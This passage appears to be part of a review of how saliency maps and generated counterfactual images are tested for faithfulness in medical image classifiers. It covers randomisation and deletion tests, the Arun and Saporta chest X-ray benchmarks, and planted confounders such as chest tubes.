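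The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the classifier's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Large activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, and the larger activations' total contribution to a randomised unit is positive, the smaller ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

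Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because they have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then change only a little, but the test would give it a lower rating for this.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results of these checks also depend on how one randomises the weights.

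Binder and colleagues conclude that the test works only as a pass-or-fail check. A map that doesn't change when the classifier's behaviour changes completely is still a bad explanation. Among methods whose maps do change, a larger change is not evidence of a better explanation.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) later tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reduced the influence of static by averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another.

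They also proposed a test that doesn't compare maps directly. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy after complete randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

No method performed best on all four combinations of network and dataset. This test avoids the problems with SSIM, but it ignores position. Shuffling a map's pixels would not change its entropy, so a map that marked entirely the wrong places could get the same result as a correct one.

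### Deleting what the map marks

Unlike randomisation, which changes the classifier, a deletion test changes the image. It replaces the pixels that have the highest values in the map, runs the same classifier again and records how far the score falls. If the map is faithful, the fall should be large, because the classifier depends on the pixels that were replaced.

The two kinds of test can disagree. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-rated patches of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

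Deletion tests can mislead because an X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may change the classifier's score. Suppose a square over the lesion lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40. If a square of the same size over healthy lung lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60, more than half of the first fall could be due to the square rather than the loss of the lesion.

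The result also depends on what replaces the pixels. In medXGAN's deletion test, Dravid and colleagues replaced them with the image's average brightness, because black or white pixels could push a classifier of greyscale images towards one class. Blurring a patch keeps its colours but removes its texture, so it looks less strange. But if the classifier relies on the patch's overall brightness, blurring will hardly change the score.

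One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a classifier on them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses a test called remove-and-retrain, which deletes the pixels marked by the saliency map from the training images and trains a new classifier on the result. If the new classifier is much less accurate, the deleted pixels contained important information.

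However, the new classifier may use other information. Suppose both a lesion and a chest tube predict disease, and the original classifier uses only the tube. A faithful map marks the tube. With the tubes deleted, the new classifier learns to use the lesions and stays accurate, so the map appears to have failed. The test measures how much the deleted pixels help predict the label, which may differ from how much the original classifier used them.

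A generator can fill the gap with something plausible instead, as Agarwal and Nguyen did in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020). If $R$ is the deleted region, the effect becomes

$$\Delta = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \text{ with } R \text{ refilled})\big],$$

where the average is over the fillings that the generator considers likely, given the rest of the image. In the example with the lesion, the generator might draw clear lung and lower the score from 0.90 to 0.25. Refilling a healthy patch might leave the score at 0.90. This is a much cleaner result than the one with grey squares.

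But the generator fills a gap based on what surrounds it. If we delete the middle of a chest tube, the generator will probably redraw it from the two ends that remain. If it does, the score stays at 0.90 and the tube appears irrelevant, even if the classifier relies on it entirely. Filling the gap with a grey square might have revealed the dependence. The generator-based test therefore measures what a region adds beyond what its surroundings predict, and it can hide a confounder that extends past the edge of the gap. Testing the tube requires deleting all of it, along with anything else in the image that would lead the generator to redraw it.

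### Chest X-rays and untrained networks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images with outlines of any pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had 14,863 images with boxes around signs of pneumonia.

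They first measured how well the maps located the disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map marks. The area combines the two over all possible cut-offs, and a perfect map gets 1. For comparison, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images, which gives the same map for every patient, and trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

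| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which rates whole regions instead of single pixels, was significantly better than the average outline. A doctor could have found the disease at least as well by looking where it usually is as by using the maps from most of the methods.

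Next, they randomised the classifier's weights. A method passed if its maps for the trained and randomised networks were less alike than its maps for two different X-rays. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, while XRAI failed on both. Guided Backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, which used different images and a different criterion for passing. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

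They also trained the same architecture twice and compared the maps from the two networks. XRAI was the most consistent, with an average SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of the image, was the least consistent, with 0.176 and 0.270.

Consistency is reassuring only if the maps also depend on the classifier. A map that depended only on the X-ray would be perfectly consistent, and XRAI's failure in the randomisation test suggests that some of its consistency comes from the X-ray. Inconsistent maps can also be correct, since two networks with the same accuracy may use different features. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not match.

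All eight methods failed at least one of the tests. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs to locate a disease train a network to do so.

### Comparing the maps with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compares how well saliency maps and radiologists locate findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and their outlines served as the correct answers. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same X-rays, which showed how closely experts agree. The paper tests seven saliency methods, using an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and architecture.

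They measured the overlap between two outlines as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. They also counted a hit when the highest point of the map, or the point a radiologist had chosen, fell inside the correct outline. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination. According to the July 2022 preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

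The results varied widely between findings. The overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst compared with the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. It did better when the classifier was more confident.

The classifier recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps' average overlap was only 0.163 and their hit rate 0.357. The overlap may be low partly because tubes are thin. If a tube 3 pixels wide runs through a block of 32 by 32 pixels, a map that marks the right block has an overlap of only 96/1,024, or 0.09. The low hit rate is harder to explain this way. The maps may have marked the wrong place, or the classifier may have recognised the devices from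 something nearby.

Saporta and colleagues point out that it is difficult to know whether the classifier or the saliency method causes poor overlap. The same is true of good overlap. Suppose a classifier recognises pneumothorax only by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, while a radiologist outlines the air beside the lung. A faithful map would mark the tube and barely overlap with the outline. An unfaithful method that always marks the air would overlap well. Overlap can therefore favour the wrong method, as doctors' ratings can.

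Overlap therefore measures agreement with the expert, and it measures faithfulness only if we already know that the classifier uses what the expert outlined. A coarse map can also cover both the tube and the air, so that a radiologist sees the disease marked and trusts the classifier too much.

In Arun and colleagues' experiments, the pneumonia maps from two of the eight methods, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, overlapped the experts' boxes more when the network was untrained than when it was trained. The untrained network's overlap can't have come from anything it had learned about pneumonia.

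The same ambiguity affects newer work. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had made them. Of these maps, 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The maps are too poor for locating lesions, but they could still be faithful if the classifier used something other than the lesions.

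### Planting a confounder

Researchers who decide what a classifier will rely on don't need a radiologist's outline to check a saliency map. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks worked this way, and their maps marked the right objects. But the added shapes were large and obvious, and anyone looking at the maps knew what to expect.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on images in which artificial signals accompanied certain labels, and confirmed that the classifiers relied on these signals. The explanations they tested, including saliency maps, were ineffective when the user did not know what signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes made a classifier appear to rely on an artificial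 signal when it did not.

Any heatmap will have difficulty showing that a classifier responds to blur. It can mark the blurred background, but a viewer will probably think of the objects there. Similarly, a heatmap can't show that a classifier responds to the exposure of an X-ray, because exposure has no location.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) obtained a more favourable result in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added three kinds of artificial confounder to chest X-rays and tested six explanation methods. Two of the six, SHAP and Attri-Net, reliably identified the faulty classifiers. SHAP estimates each region's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of visible and hidden regions. Attri-Net is a classifier that uses a generator to make counterfactual maps for each disease and bases its prediction on them.

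Checking whether a map marks a known confounder is much easier than noticing an unknown one. A method can therefore do well in tests with known confounders and still be of little use to a hospital that doesn't know what is wrong with its classifier.

### Giving both kinds of explanation the same test

Most of the direct comparisons discussed earlier measured confidence, understanding or preference. The deletion test in the medXGAN study instead used the classifier itself, and medXGAN did better than Grad-CAM.

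medXGAN could have filled the gaps with healthy tissue, but Dravid and colleagues used average brightness for both methods to keep the comparison fair. In one of their examples, medXGAN marked two brain tumours, while Grad-CAM marked one tumour and an eye. They mention randomising the classifier's weights and shuffling the labels as ways to validate medXGAN further.

This test scores an edit only by which pixels it changes, so an edit that correctly shows a tumour growing scores no higher than one that changes the same pixels in a meaningless way.

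Pairs of images with a known difference would allow a better comparison. Suppose we take X-rays without a chest tube and paste a real tube into a copy of each. Classifier A's average score is 0.30 for the originals and 0.85 for the copies, while classifier B's is 0.30 for the originals and 0.31 for the copies. We then know how much the tube matters to each classifier without using any explanation method.

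We can then explain both copies with each method. A faithful saliency map should put much of its total value on the tube for A and very little there for B. A faithful edit that lowers the score should remove or fade the tube for A and leave it unchanged for B. We can compare the methods by how well each separates the two classifiers, even though one produces a heatmap and the other an image.

A generator could also make the pairs, which would be useful for changes that are hard to paste, such as a larger heart. But a different generator should make the edits. Otherwise the edits would have an unfair advantage, because we would already know that their generator can draw the feature.

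### What each can establish

Rahman and colleagues note in their review that one explanation method is rarely a direct substitute for another. The differences are easiest to see with an occlusion map, a type of saliency map made by covering one region of the image at a time and shading that region by how far the classifier's score falls. Let $a$ be 1 if an X-ray contains a lesion and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for a chest tube.

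Suppose the score is $\max(a, b)$, so that either feature is enough for a score of 1. If both are present, covering only the lesion or only the tube leaves the score at 1, so the map is blank. An edit that lowers the score to 0 has to remove both, so it reveals both.

Now suppose the score is $\min(a, b)$, which means the classifier needs both. Covering either one lowers the score to 0, so the map marks both. But the smallest edit that lowers the score removes only one of them, so a viewer may never learn about the other.

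A counterfactual image shows what kind of change matters, and it can also be checked directly. We can run the classifier on the images before and after the edit, so we know that the changes together are enough to alter its answer. A gradient or Grad-CAM map can't be checked this way until someone deletes or alters the pixels it marks.

A gradient map is computed without a generator, on the original X-ray, including any details that a generator's copy would leave out. No learned prior can add a tube to it. If the classifier uses a shortcut that the generator cannot draw, the gradient map may be the only sign of it.

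Neither a gradient map nor an edited image can prove that a classifier ignores a feature. A gradient map can miss a pixel that the whole score depends on, as in the example with a brightness of 3, and an edit leaves a feature unchanged if changing something else is enough to change the classifier's output.

A disagreement between a saliency map and a generated image can therefore be useful. If a gradient map marks the corner of an X-ray but the edited image shows no change there, the generator may have failed to reproduce that corner. Its unedited copy might show only a grey smudge where the original has the word "PORTABLE". One can then cover the word in the original X-ray, separately cover an equally large area in another corner, and see whether the classifier's score falls only when the word is hidden.
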